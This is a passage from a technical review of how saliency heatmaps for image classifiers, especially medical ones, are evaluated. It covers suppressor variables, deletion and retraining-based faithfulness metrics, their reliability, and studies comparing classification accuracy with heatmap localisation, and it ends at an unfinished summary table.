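$$e_2 = \alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

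where $c$ is the correlation between the noise in the two features and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of that noise. The importance is above zero whenever the noise is correlated. With $c = 0.8$ and both standard deviations equal to 1, the suppressor scores 0.39 and the informative feature 1.12.

The same thing happens in images. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) used generated images in which some pixels were known to be related to the class and others, the suppressors, only carried shared noise. It applied a range of explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, to linear classifiers trained on these images. Most of the methods could not distinguish the informative pixels from the suppressors. The paper also describes how this could mislead a doctor. Suppose the normal level of a blood marker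 differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A good model will use the patient's sex to correct the marker, and a doctor who sees "sex" highlighted may wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor.

Researchers disagree about whether highlighting a suppressor is an error. Wilming and colleagues hold that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor may have no effect on the target in the real world, so an explanation that includes one is a poor guide to action. On this view, a better map shows how each feature varies with the model's output across the dataset. In the example above, the covariance of $x_2$ with $x_1 - x_2$ is zero, so the map would not highlight the corner. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear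 Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to more complex models by correcting the weights of a local linear approximation such as LIME's. It reports fewer highlighted suppressors on a synthetic benchmark.

A map corrected in this way, however, shows where information about the disease is, and it leaves out the corner even though painting over the corner would change the diagnosis. That omission is a fault for someone auditing the model, who might need to know, for instance, that the model will go wrong at a hospital where the brightness of the corner no longer tracks the exposure of the lesion.

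Low overlap can therefore result from a suppressor, as well as from a poor heatmap or a shortcut. A deletion test can't distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut, because removing either one changes the output. Testing whether the highlighted feature predicts the label by itself does distinguish them. A hospital marker that appears only on positive images predicts the label perfectly, while the empty corner predicts it no better than chance.

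## How far can the metrics themselves be trusted?

Most faithfulness metrics, including deletion and insertion, score a heatmap by how the classifier's output changes on damaged images. If the classifier was trained only on whole X-rays, greying out part of an image may lower its output because the image no longer resembles the training data, even if the hidden part contains nothing the classifier uses. This is the main objection to such metrics, and researchers have proposed several fixes. They have also tested the metrics directly by checking whether the rankings are consistent and whether a meaningless heatmap gets a bad score.

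### Damage or lost evidence?

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. This cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks of the same design, trained on photographs altered this way, reached 63.53%. Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 percentage points lost, so most of the fall occurred because the original network had not been trained on such images rather than because information was missing.

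The damage depends on the shape of the holes, so it does not cancel out when heatmaps are compared. A deletion test can score a scattered heatmap above a smooth one simply because many small holes disrupt the classifier sooner.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a fix called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The researcher makes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the most salient 10% of pixels with the mean colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The researcher then repeats this with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels replaced. If the pixels marked as most salient were the informative ones, the new networks' accuracy should drop sharply.

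Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained 450 networks per dataset to compare 18 versions of saliency methods, with five networks for each version at each level of pixel removal. Input gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than ranking pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy maps, did far better.

ROAR also measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the one the heatmaps explain. In the four-region example, H1 ranks the lesion first and H2 the marker. If we remove regions in H1's order, a retrained network can learn the marker instead, and in H2's order it can learn the lesion. Accuracy stays at 100% in both cases until the last region is gone. ROAR therefore gives the two heatmaps the same score whichever model they explain, whereas deletion AUC separates them clearly. Hooker and colleagues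 acknowledge that redundant features can delay the drop in accuracy in this way.

Their demonstration on artificial data also shows that retraining changes what the test measures. They generated 16 features, only four of which depended on the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed the other 12 features first, which they considered the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With ROAR, which retrains the model after each removal, accuracy held until they began removing the four informative features.

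Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR. But all 16 features share a source of noise, and the linear model uses the 12 uninformative ones to cancel it, as with the suppressors described earlier. The original model therefore does depend on those 12, as the test without retraining showed, even though ROAR correctly showed that they carry no information about the label.

### In-filling and fine-tuning

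Retraining can also teach the network to predict the label from the holes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the network must classify whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap highlights the object, so the test cuts a hole on that side. The retrained network can then infer the answer from the hole's position, so its accuracy doesn't drop and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

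They express this with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask showing which pixels were removed, and $x'$ the image after filling the holes, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels reveal, which the test is meant to measure. The second is what the shape of the mask reveals. The third offsets the second but vanishes if the mask is visible in the filled image, as it is when every hole has the same distinctive colour.

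The remedy, called ROAD ("remove and debias"), estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, so that the removal is hard to detect. Rong and colleagues found that rankings then depended less on whether the most or the least salient pixels were removed first. Skipping the retraining made no significant difference, saved up to 99% of the computation and let them test the original network.

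The score now reflects how the classifier responds when a region blends into its surroundings. That suits a small metal marker, but fluid around the lung appears as a large white area. If the test removes scattered pixels from that area, filling the gaps to match the white pixels around them may restore what the test was supposed to remove.

The style of a heatmap affects its ROAR and ROAD scores. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, altered finished heatmaps without consulting the model or the data. Such processing cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They attribute this to ROAR giving blurry masks better scores, and found the same pattern with ROAD. Grad-CAM maps are blurry by construction, so they may benefit from this bias.

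*F-Fidelity* (2024) takes a third approach and fine-tunes the classifier on images with randomly masked parts before testing the heatmaps. The masks don't depend on any heatmap, so their shape can't reveal what a heatmap found, and one round of fine-tuning can serve every saliency method. To validate the metric, the researchers added increasing amounts of random error to an explanation method, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. On images, time series and text, *F-Fidelity* recovered that ranking better than existing metrics. This check assumes the original heatmaps were better than noise, which Karimov and colleagues could not reliably show for Grad-CAM on infant hearts.

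| Repair | Extra cost | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Does the classifier's output fall when the region is visibly damaged? |
| ROAR | New networks for every method and level of removal | Can a new network manage without these pixels? |
| ROAD | A fill for every altered image | Does the classifier's output fall when the region blends into its surroundings? |
| F-Fidelity | Fine-tuning for each classifier | Does a version of the classifier that is used to masks need these pixels? |

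### Does the ranking hold from image to image?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a way of testing metrics from psychology, where researchers also have to measure things they can't observe directly. They treated each image as a judge that ranks several saliency methods and calculated how far the judges agreed. The statistic is Krippendorff's alpha:

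$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are no more alike than random ones. Suppose a metric compares two methods and ranks the same one higher on 75% of a large set of images. The rankings from two randomly chosen images then differ 37.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so alpha is 0.25. If the share is 90% instead of 75%, alpha is 0.64. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

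Tomsett and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and tested four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 images. The highest alpha for any metric was 0.48, for AOPC with the mean colour as the fill. Without the edge detector, which AOPC ranked low fairly consistently, it was 0.37. With random colours as the fill, the corresponding values were 0.22 and 0.13. Metrics meant to measure the same thing were also only weakly correlated. For each saliency method, the correlation across images between AOPC and a metric that alters one pixel at a time was between 0.00 and 0.34.

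The order of removal reversed the ranking. SHAP and a method that multiplies the gradient by the image did best when the most salient pixels were removed first, while the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best when the least salient were removed first. A plausible reason, given by Tomsett and colleagues, is that edge-like maps assign low saliency to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little that the classifier needs. Very confident predictions also contributed, since SHAP's poor result improved on images the network was less sure about.

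Average scores can be precise even when alphas are this low. With 10,000 images, Tomsett and colleagues' confidence intervals for the mean scores were very narrow. If a metric scores one method higher than another on 75% of images, the same method will win in almost any large sample. But if that method is in fact better on every image, the metric will rank the two heatmaps wrongly for one patient in four. Low agreement may also reflect real differences, because different methods may work best on different images.

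If unfamiliar images cause the inconsistency, a classifier trained on masked images should give more consistent rankings. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tested this with a ResNet-50, five datasets, 12 saliency methods and eight metrics. They added masked images to the training data and used a loss function that discourages overconfidence. On photographs of cars, alpha rose from 0.071 to 0.360 for a one-step deletion test, but fell from 0.527 to 0.419 for a metric that unblurs one patch at a time. The average gain across all datasets and metrics was only 0.067.

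Unfamiliar images therefore seem to explain part of the inconsistency, but probably not most of it. Gomez and Mouchère report that training time grows with each added batch of altered images, and that with the extra training, accuracy on intact photographs of birds fell from 76.6% to 73.9%. The extra training also changes the classifier, so a hospital that wants to check its existing one would be testing a different one.

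In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), Fresz, Loercher and Huber obtained higher alphas by avoiding deletion. They arranged four photographs in a square mosaic, two from the target class and two from other classes, and measured the share of positive saliency that fell on the target photographs. With a ResNet50, alpha was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for mosaics from all ImageNet classes. With a smaller network, VGG11, alpha stayed below 0.6.

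This metric is closer to localisation than to deletion because it relies on the assumption that the evidence for a class lies in the photographs of that class. This is reasonable for cats and cars but doubtful for two similar breeds of dog. Fresz and colleagues also point out that a method could get a perfect score by highlighting a single pixel in the right photograph. A metric that ranked saliency methods alphabetically would have an alpha of 1, so high reliability doesn't establish that a metric measures the right thing.

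### Meaningless maps and disagreeing metrics

A more direct test is to give the metrics heatmaps that are known to be meaningless. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared nine saliency methods with random noise, an edge filter and a central blob in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with a third. None of the six faithfulness metrics consistently ranked all three null maps near the bottom. With ResNet-50, both pixel deletion and a version that removes square patches ranked random noise highly. Removing the areas that a noise map marks as important scatters holes over the whole image, so this result would be expected if the metrics were rewarding damage to the image.

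Stassin and colleagues also repeated the tests with black, white and two kinds of random fill. For pixel deletion, the correlation (Kendall's tau) between the rankings from two fills was sometimes below 0.2, meaning that fewer than 60% of pairs of methods were in the same order in both rankings. Patch deletion was much steadier, with correlations above 0.85 for every pair of fills, so a metric can be robust to the choice of fill and still give noise a high score.

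*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, by Klein, Lüth and colleagues, presents LATEC, the largest comparison up to 2024. This benchmark covers 17 saliency methods and 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness, and includes 326,790 heatmaps and 378,000 scores. The data range from photographs and retinal scans to three-dimensional medical images. Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks that different metrics gave each saliency method varied less than random ranks would. For the faithfulness metrics on two-dimensional images, the ranks varied less than random ones in only 44% of cases.

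Agreement between the metrics depended heavily on the saliency method. By this test, they always agreed about Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, and never about occlusion. Grad-CAM ranked 3rd of 17 on IROF and 4th on ROAD, but 11th on insertion and 12th on deletion. A researcher could therefore truthfully describe Grad-CAM as one of the best methods or as below average, depending on the metric they chose.

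In LATEC, Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carried over from one dataset or network to another, although less so for the Grad-CAM family. Stassin and colleagues instead found large differences between datasets and networks. The findings may differ partly because LATEC ranks methods by median scores, which smooths out variation between images. If Klein and colleagues are right, much of the disagreement between metrics is systematic, which would also follow from Shanklin and colleagues' 2026 analysis of the choices built into each metric. However, Klein and colleagues found no substantial gain in faithfulness from SmoothGrad or VarGrad, the methods that did best under ROAR.

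### Four layers of one brain-tumour network

*From Classification to Clinical Trust* (Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues, November 2026) shows how the choice of metric can decide which heatmap a paper recommends. The researchers trained a three-dimensional network to distinguish two kinds of brain tumour, glioma and meningioma, on MRI scans. On 450 test patients, it had an accuracy of 96% and an AUROC of 0.993. They then made heatmaps from four depths of the network, which they call Layers 1 to 4.

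Grad-CAM produced the maps for Layers 1 to 3. Layer 4 has a grid of only 4 × 4 × 4 cells, each about as wide as an average tumour, so a decoder produced a finer map for that layer. The decoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the scan from the classifier's features.

The last column below shows how much more the classifier's confidence fell after masking the most salient 10% of the scan than after masking a random 10%. That column and the pointing game cover 420 patients with confident, correct predictions, and the other two columns cover all 450.

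| Heatmap | Pointing game | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) | Extra fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 21.9% | 0.584 | **0.919** | 0.233 |
| Layer 2 | 6.4% | 0.616 | 0.851 | **0.291** |
| Layer 3 | 13.1% | 0.620 | 0.655 | 0.072 |
| Layer 4, with decoder | **80.2%** | **0.506** | 0.887 | 0.217 |
| Random | about 1.8% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

Reporting only the pointing game and deletion would favour Layer 4, while reporting only insertion would favour Layer 1. Layer 2 has the largest extra fall in confidence, though its lead over Layers 1 and 4 is not statistically significant. The peak of its heatmap also misses the tumour in more than nine out of ten patients. Pagonis and colleagues suggest that insertion favours broad maps, while deletion and the pointing game favour precise ones. They state in their appendix that Layer 4 significantly outperformed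 Layer 1 on insertion, but the table there lists 0.887 for Layer 4 and 0.919 for Layer 1.

The results for meningioma illustrate the masked-input problem. Masking the top 10% of the Layer 4 map lowered the network's confidence by 0.309 more than random masking did, which should have left it at about 0.7 or less. Yet the deletion AUC for meningioma was 0.845. If both tests used the same fill, confidence must have risen again as more of the scan was masked. A tendency to classify heavily masked scans as meningioma would explain that rise, whereas the loss of evidence for meningioma would not.

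The high hit rate of the Layer 4 map also needs caution, because the calculation starts from the average brightness of the reconstructed scan, not from the score for glioma or meningioma. When Pagonis and colleagues replaced the Layer 4 features with zeros, the map still hit the tumour in 71.7% of patients, and the extra fall in confidence rose from 0.217 to 0.396. Removing the detailed features from Layer 1 instead cut the hit rate to 8.6%. The map may therefore partly reflect how tumours stand out in a scan, regardless of the classifier's prediction. A null map based on the scan's brightness alone would help test this.

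### Abandon heatmaps or report the disagreement?

Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) argue in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* that existing evaluations don't compare heatmaps fairly or meaningfully, because each rests on implicit assumptions. They add that heatmaps reveal too little about a network's accuracy or how it relates one class to another. Their argument, followed to its conclusion, is against presenting heatmaps as explanations at all, because readers have little reason to accept either of two conflicting heatmaps if nobody can establish which is better. The experiment by Kares and colleagues supports the second complaint, since people with technical training misjudged a classifier's accuracy after seeing its heatmaps.

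Klein and colleagues draw a milder conclusion and recommend using many metrics, ranking the methods separately on each, and reporting the spread of the ranks along with the average. On this view, a method that comes 3rd on one metric and 12th on another should not be summarised as roughly 8th, because the difference between its ranks is also a finding.

The evidence fits the milder conclusion better. Much of the disagreement has identifiable causes that a researcher can vary, such as the fill, the shape of the holes and the order of removal. Flawed metrics still catch failures that could otherwise appear in print unchallenged. Heatmaps from layer 3 of the brain-tumour network scored worse than random on insertion, and Grad-CAM scored worse than noise in two of the tests on infant hearts.

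But adding metrics helps only if they have different weaknesses. Deletion, AOPC and IROF all work by feeding the classifier damaged images, so a heatmap that is good at disrupting images could score well on all three. Because rankings change so much from image to image, Zhang and colleagues' scepticism is also harder to answer for a single printed heatmap than for an average over a test set. For one patient, it is often better to test the specific claim. If painting over a chest drain in grey, blurring it and filling it in from its surroundings all make the predicted probability collapse, but the same changes to a similar area elsewhere do not, image damage is unlikely to explain the drop.

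## Where have accuracy and heatmap quality come apart?

Several studies have measured classification performance and heatmap quality on the same classifiers. In some, a classifier performs very well on a finding that its heatmaps usually miss, or the heatmaps of the best classifier overlap least with the lesions. But one study reports that better classifiers have better heatmaps. Most of these studies score localisation, so a low score may reflect the classifier, the saliency method or the lesion outline used for comparison.

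### Ten findings on the same X-rays

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared heatmaps with radiologists' outlines on the CheXpert test set, which has 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists outlined ten findings to provide the reference regions. Radiologists often disagree about where a finding ends, so three others outlined the same findings independently. The overlap between their outlines and the reference regions served as a human benchmark.

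The study covered seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, and three network designs. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally localised best, so Saporta and colleagues compared that combination with the radiologists. They averaged the predictions and heatmaps of several saved versions of the network and turned each heatmap into a mask with Otsu's method. The main scores include only X-rays on which the classifier correctly detected the finding, so missed diagnoses can't explain low overlap.

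The gap was clearest for support devices, a label that covers pacemakers, catheters and tubes. The AUROC was 0.969, one of the highest of the ten labels, but the average IoU was only 0.163 (95% confidence interval 0.154 to 0.172). The peak of the heatmap fell on a device in 35.7% of cases, while the benchmark radiologists hit a device more than 90% of the time when they marked a single point for each finding.

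The shape of the devices probably explains much of this. With the 320 × 320 pixel input used here, a DenseNet-121 has Grad-CAM cells 32 pixels wide. If a tube 5 pixels wide runs down a column of these cells and the heatmap highlights exactly that column, the IoU is only 5/32, or 0.16, even though the heatmap is as good as the grid allows. The classifier can also get the label right by recognising one device, or part of one, whereas the radiologists outlined every device in the image. A classifier can therefore rely on the devices and still have a low IoU, but readers could not have inferred from the AUROC of 0.969 that the heatmaps would be so imprecise.

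Across the ten findings, Grad-CAM's IoU was on average 26.6% below the human benchmark (18.1% to 35.0%), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (15.0% to 43.2%). These are relative differences, so an IoU of 0.44 against a benchmark of 0.60 would be about 27% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for IoU and 65.9% for hit rate. The benchmark was also far from perfect, since the radiologists' IoU was 0.720 even for an enlarged heart, the finding on which they agreed best.

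Grad-CAM had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists on two of the ten findings, atelectasis and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), and its lead on consolidation was 56.1%. Its IoU was significantly lower on five findings, and the remaining three showed no clear difference. Grad-CAM had no significant lead in hit rate on any finding, so its advantage seems to concern the extent of the highlighted area more than its position. Consolidation often has blurred edges, so a large smooth patch may happen to match one radiologist's outline better than another radiologist's tighter drawing does.

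Heatmap overlap was better for large findings and worse for elongated or irregular ones. *XBench* (2025), a separate benchmark covering 36 findings and 12,601 cases, tested seven models that match X-rays to text descriptions. Their heatmaps were also poor for small lesions. *XBench* reports localisation metrics (pointing game, Dice and IoU) alongside AUROC and accuracy for the same models.

The detailed figures from Saporta and colleagues come from the July 2022 version of their preprint. The abstract of the journal article, published that October, reports the same main conclusions, except that it no longer lists findings that occur in several places at once among those with the largest gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists. In the preprint, the number of places had a significant effect on that gap only when measured by hit rate, and no significant effect on Grad-CAM's own scores.

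Averaging over several saved versions of the network also improved the heatmaps. The best single version had a lower IoU than the ensemble on all ten findings and a lower hit rate on six. A paper that shows heatmaps from one network should therefore not support them with localisation scores measured on an ensemble.

### Plausible heatmaps beside wrong labels

AUROC summarises performance over a whole test set, but a clinician sees one prediction at a time and may use the heatmap to judge whether that prediction is right. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, examined how far this use of heatmaps is justified. They used 15,000 images from VinDr-CXR, a public dataset in which several radiologists drew boxes around findings, and kept the boxes that at least two of three readers supported. They made 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps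 from three networks: DenseNet-121, ConvNeXtV2-Tiny and Swin-B, a transformer adapted by training a small set of added weights.

Even for correct predictions, the highest average share of saliency inside the boxes marking the abnormality was 15.3%. This low share may be partly due to Integrated Gradients, which scatters saliency over many single pixels; Grad-CAM generally localised better in Saporta and colleagues' comparison. It is also unclear how 15.3% compares with chance, which depends on how much of the X-ray the boxes cover.

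Zain and colleagues calculated a chance level for one group of errors, in which the network predicted the wrong finding on an X-ray that showed a real abnormality. The saliency was concentrated on the abnormality more than chance would predict. The excess was small (9.8%) but very unlikely to be luck (p = 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁶). A reviewer could see a real abnormality highlighted and accept the wrong diagnosis.

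The heatmap also highlighted the finding in 51.4% of the cases where the transformer missed it. These "attentive" misses included every missed case of an enlarged heart. Those cases are weaker evidence than a highlighted nodule would be, because the heart is large and central in the X-ray and saliency can easily fall on it by chance. Each heatmap was also generated for the class with the highest score, which was not necessarily the missed one, so a highlighted region may have contributed to a different label.

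DenseNet-121 narrowly failed a check of whether its maps depended on what it had learned. After Zain and colleagues randomised its weights, the new maps still correlated with the originals at 0.512, compared with 0.263 for ConvNeXtV2-Tiny and −0.164 for the transformer. Their rule for choosing maps also excluded pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis, and all the images came from one dataset. They conclude only that overlap with a box should not count as evidence that the diagnosis is right.

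Saporta and colleagues, by contrast, found that the more confident the classifier was, the better its Grad-CAM map overlapped with the outline. The rank correlation was positive for all ten findings and reached 0.690 for pleural effusion and 0.734 for pneumothorax, though the pneumothorax figure comes from 11 cases. Pooled over 2,365 cases, it was 0.285 (0.239 to 0.331), which is too weak for a clinician to infer much about an individual heatmap from the classifier's confidence.

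Even that figure may overstate the link, because this analysis included the classifier's errors. A false alarm has no outline for the heatmap to overlap, so its IoU is always zero. If false alarms tend to have lower probabilities than correct detections, confidence and IoU will be correlated even if confidence makes no difference to heatmaps of real findings. In their analysis of the full dataset, Saporta and colleagues also report blanking the mask when the probability fell below a cut-off. If they did so here too, that rule created part of the correlation. They suggest that heatmaps may be safer to use with confident positive predictions, but consider them too unreliable for validating individual decisions.

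### A cataract everywhere in the photograph

Faithfulness can also differ sharply between classes that a network recognises almost equally well. *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* (Abinash and Krishnamoorthy, 2026) describes a classifier trained on photographs of the back of the eye. The classifier runs on ordinary hardware, and "quantum-inspired" refers only to the mathematics of one layer. Abinash and Krishnamoorthy measured its performance on 633 test images and ran deletion and insertion on 20 of them, five per class.

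| Class | F1 score | AUROC | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract | 0.958 | 0.997 | 0.640 | 0.618 | −0.022 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.518 | 0.578 | 0.060 |
| Glaucoma | 0.885 | 0.989 | 0.331 | 0.446 | 0.115 |
| Normal | 0.905 | 0.992 | 0.507 | 0.547 | 0.040 |

The F1 score combines the share of actual positive cases the classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

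The last column gives a rough test of whether the heatmaps rank regions better than chance. If deletion and insertion use the same fill, a random ranking has the same expected AUC on both, because a random order is still random when reversed. A faithful heatmap should therefore have a higher AUC for insertion than for deletion. For cataract, the insertion AUC was slightly lower, so if both tests used the same fill, reversing the ranking would have improved both scores.

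The network still recognised cataract with an AUROC of 0.997. The mismatch may arise because a cataract clouds the lens, which lowers the contrast and sharpness of the whole photograph, so no small region holds the evidence. Removing one area leaves the haze everywhere else. If the insertion test starts from a blurred copy, as in Petsiuk and colleagues' original version, that copy may look like a photograph taken through a cataract.

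The deletion score fits this explanation. The highest probability the network gave any class on the test set was 0.716. If the curves use raw probabilities, the area under a cataract curve that never fell would be at most about 0.72, and the actual area was 0.640. The network's confidence in cataract therefore stayed high through most of the deletion. It may tend to label damaged photographs as cataract, much as the brain-tumour network described earlier seemed to do with meningioma. In that case, the score depends more on how the network responds to the damage than on the quality of the heatmap.

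Glaucoma was the hardest class for the network but had the largest gap between insertion and deletion AUC. The main evidence for glaucoma lies at the optic nerve head, a compact target that a heatmap can highlight. Abinash and Krishnamoorthy point to glaucoma's low deletion AUC as a sign of faithfulness, but glaucoma also had the lowest, and therefore worst, insertion AUC. Lower confidence throughout would reduce both AUCs, so the difference between them is more informative here than either one alone.

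Five images per class are too few to establish a general relationship between how hard a disease is to classify and how faithful its heatmaps are. The deletion scores for glaucoma had a standard deviation of 0.176, larger than the gap of 0.115. The study does show that a single faithfulness score for a whole classifier can hide a class on which the heatmaps do no better than chance. Insertion exceeds deletion by 0.048 when averaged over the four classes, so the average doesn't reveal the chance-level result for cataract.

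### Do better classifiers have better heatmaps?

da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, reports the strongest evidence that they do. The study used small microscope images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, and the task was to detect tumour tissue. Three networks had AUROCs of 0.968 (VGG19), 0.974 (ResNet50) and 0.987 (EfficientNetB3). For each network, da Silva made heatmaps with five methods and compared them with pathologists' outlines on up to 2,847 images. Over the 15 combinations of network and method, the rank correlation between AUROC and average IoU was 0.81, with a reported p-value below 0.001.

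That p-value is calculated as if the 15 combinations were separate pieces of evidence, but they contain only three AUROC values, each repeated five times. If AUROC had no connection with overlap, and each network's overlap depended on some other feature of its design, the three networks would still rank in the same order on both measures one time in six. Trying more saliency methods on the same three networks does little to rule out such a coincidence, because the same differences between the networks affect every method's results.

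Those networks differ in layer structure as well as AUROC, and layer structure can affect how well Grad-CAM or SHAP works. Because better performance accompanied better overlap, Da Silva infers that the networks are learning diagnostically relevant features, and suggests that improving the classifier may improve heatmaps more than improving the saliency method would. Both ideas are plausible, but testing them would take many networks, preferably of the same design and trained to different levels of accuracy.

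*Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* compared three networks. ConvNeXt-Tiny was the best classifier overall, but on 384 X-rays with a tumour, its thresholded heatmaps overlapped the lesion in only 23% to 24% of cases, depending on which of three Grad-CAM variants made them. For the two weaker classifiers, MobileNetV3-Large and EfficientNet-B3, the rate was 78% to 87%.

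The gap looks smaller in average IoU, which was 0.064 to 0.071 for ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.089 to 0.095 for the other two models. All three models' heatmaps overlapped the tumours poorly. ConvNeXt-Tiny may have relied on something outside the tumour, or the Grad-CAM family may suit its design less well. The paper notes that spatial overlap does not establish causal faithfulness.

These two studies don't support a general rule that accuracy and localisation rise together, or that improving one worsens the other. A benchmark with more models, such as the seven in *XBench*, is a better basis for estimating the correlation. If accuracy and overlap were unrelated, the chance that both would rank seven models in the same order is 1 in 5,040. The comparison would still need a common saliency method and a null map, so that a model didn't score higher merely because its heatmaps were larger or more central.

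Da Silva's study also tested whether the method with the best overlap was the most faithful. It was not, though the two rankings were similar:

| Method | Average IoU on EfficientNetB3 | AOPC, averaged over three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | **0.52** | 0.57 |
| LIME, averaged over three segmentations | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | **0.61** |
| LIME on square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

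SHAP ranked third on overlap but first on faithfulness, with the best deletion and insertion scores (0.21 and 0.88). The rank correlation between overlap and faithfulness is 0.70, so overlap was a fair guide to faithfulness on this task but did not identify the most faithful method. Akter and colleagues' brain-tumour networks are a stronger reason for caution, because their localisation improved without any clear gain in faithfulness.

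The size of the difference in overlap is less certain than it appears from the table. Da Silva reports that Grad-CAM++ and SHAP did not differ significantly on IoU (p = 0.12), yet gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.515 to 0.525 for one and 0.453 to 0.467 for the other. Intervals that far apart on the same images would normally produce a very small p-value. The study also has no null map. Tumour tissue can fill most of one of these small images, and a mask that large will have a high IoU wherever the heatmap peaks.

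### From everyday photographs to birds and pets

Researchers who work with everyday photographs met the problem earlier, partly because a popular score, top-1 localisation, combines classification accuracy with heatmap quality. It counts an image as correct only if the classifier's label is right and the box drawn from the heatmap overlaps the object well enough. If a classifier labels 80% of images correctly, the boxes are good for 60%, and the two are unrelated, the score is 48%. If a better final layer raises accuracy to 90% and the heatmaps stay the same, the score rises to 54%, and a reader might wrongly conclude that localisation has improved. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe et al., 2020) avoids this by scoring localisation for the object's true class, whichever class the classifier chose.

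*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared heatmaps from 84 networks trained on ImageNet with data on which parts of a photograph people use to recognise the object. As networks became more accurate, their heatmaps agreed less with the human data. Because it covers 84 networks, the study is much stronger evidence about a trend than any of the three-network studies. The trade-off was not inevitable, since training networks to match the human maps as well as the labels improved both agreement and accuracy.

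If the heatmaps can be trusted, the trend suggests that the more accurate networks used less human-like evidence. It doesn't show that their heatmaps became less faithful, because agreement with people is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

More recently, Kibria and Lafond trained the same network design in two ways and measured both accuracy and heatmap quality. One version of their bird classifier learned from species labels alone. The other first learned to produce captions such as "this bird has a red crown", then trained on the labels. The labels-only version was slightly more accurate, at 85.7% versus 84.7%, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

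The caption-trained version localised better. Under a saliency method that combines attention and gradients, 61% of its saliency fell on the background, compared with 69% for the other version, and it emphasised parts such as the beak and wings more. The same pattern appeared with a second saliency method and a larger network. On photographs of cats and dogs, the caption-trained version again placed less saliency on the background, although its accuracy was lower (92.4% against 93.8%).

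The result for faithfulness is less clear than Kibria and Lafond's summary implies. They masked patches in both orders and recorded the area under the probability curve:

| Images and training | Most salient first (lower is better) | Least salient first (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, labels only | 0.176 | **0.772** | **0.595** |
| Birds, captions first | **0.133** | 0.705 | 0.572 |
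| Pets, labels only | 0.375 | **0.774** | 0.400 |
| Pets, captions first | **0.312** | 0.757 | **0.445** |

Kibria and Lafond read the lower score in the first column as a sign that the caption-trained network depends more on the regions its heatmap highlights. But on birds, the network's probability also fell faster when they removed the least salient patches first. A network that copes badly with any masking would show the same pattern. The difference between the scores for the two removal orders largely corrects for this, since a random ranking would give about zero on any network. By that measure, the caption-trained network had slightly less faithful heatmaps on birds and more faithful ones on pets. Both differences went the same way with the second saliency method.

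### The comparisons side by side

The studies used different images, metrics and chance levels, so the scores in one row can't be ranked against those in another.

| Study | What varied | Classification result | Heatmap result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
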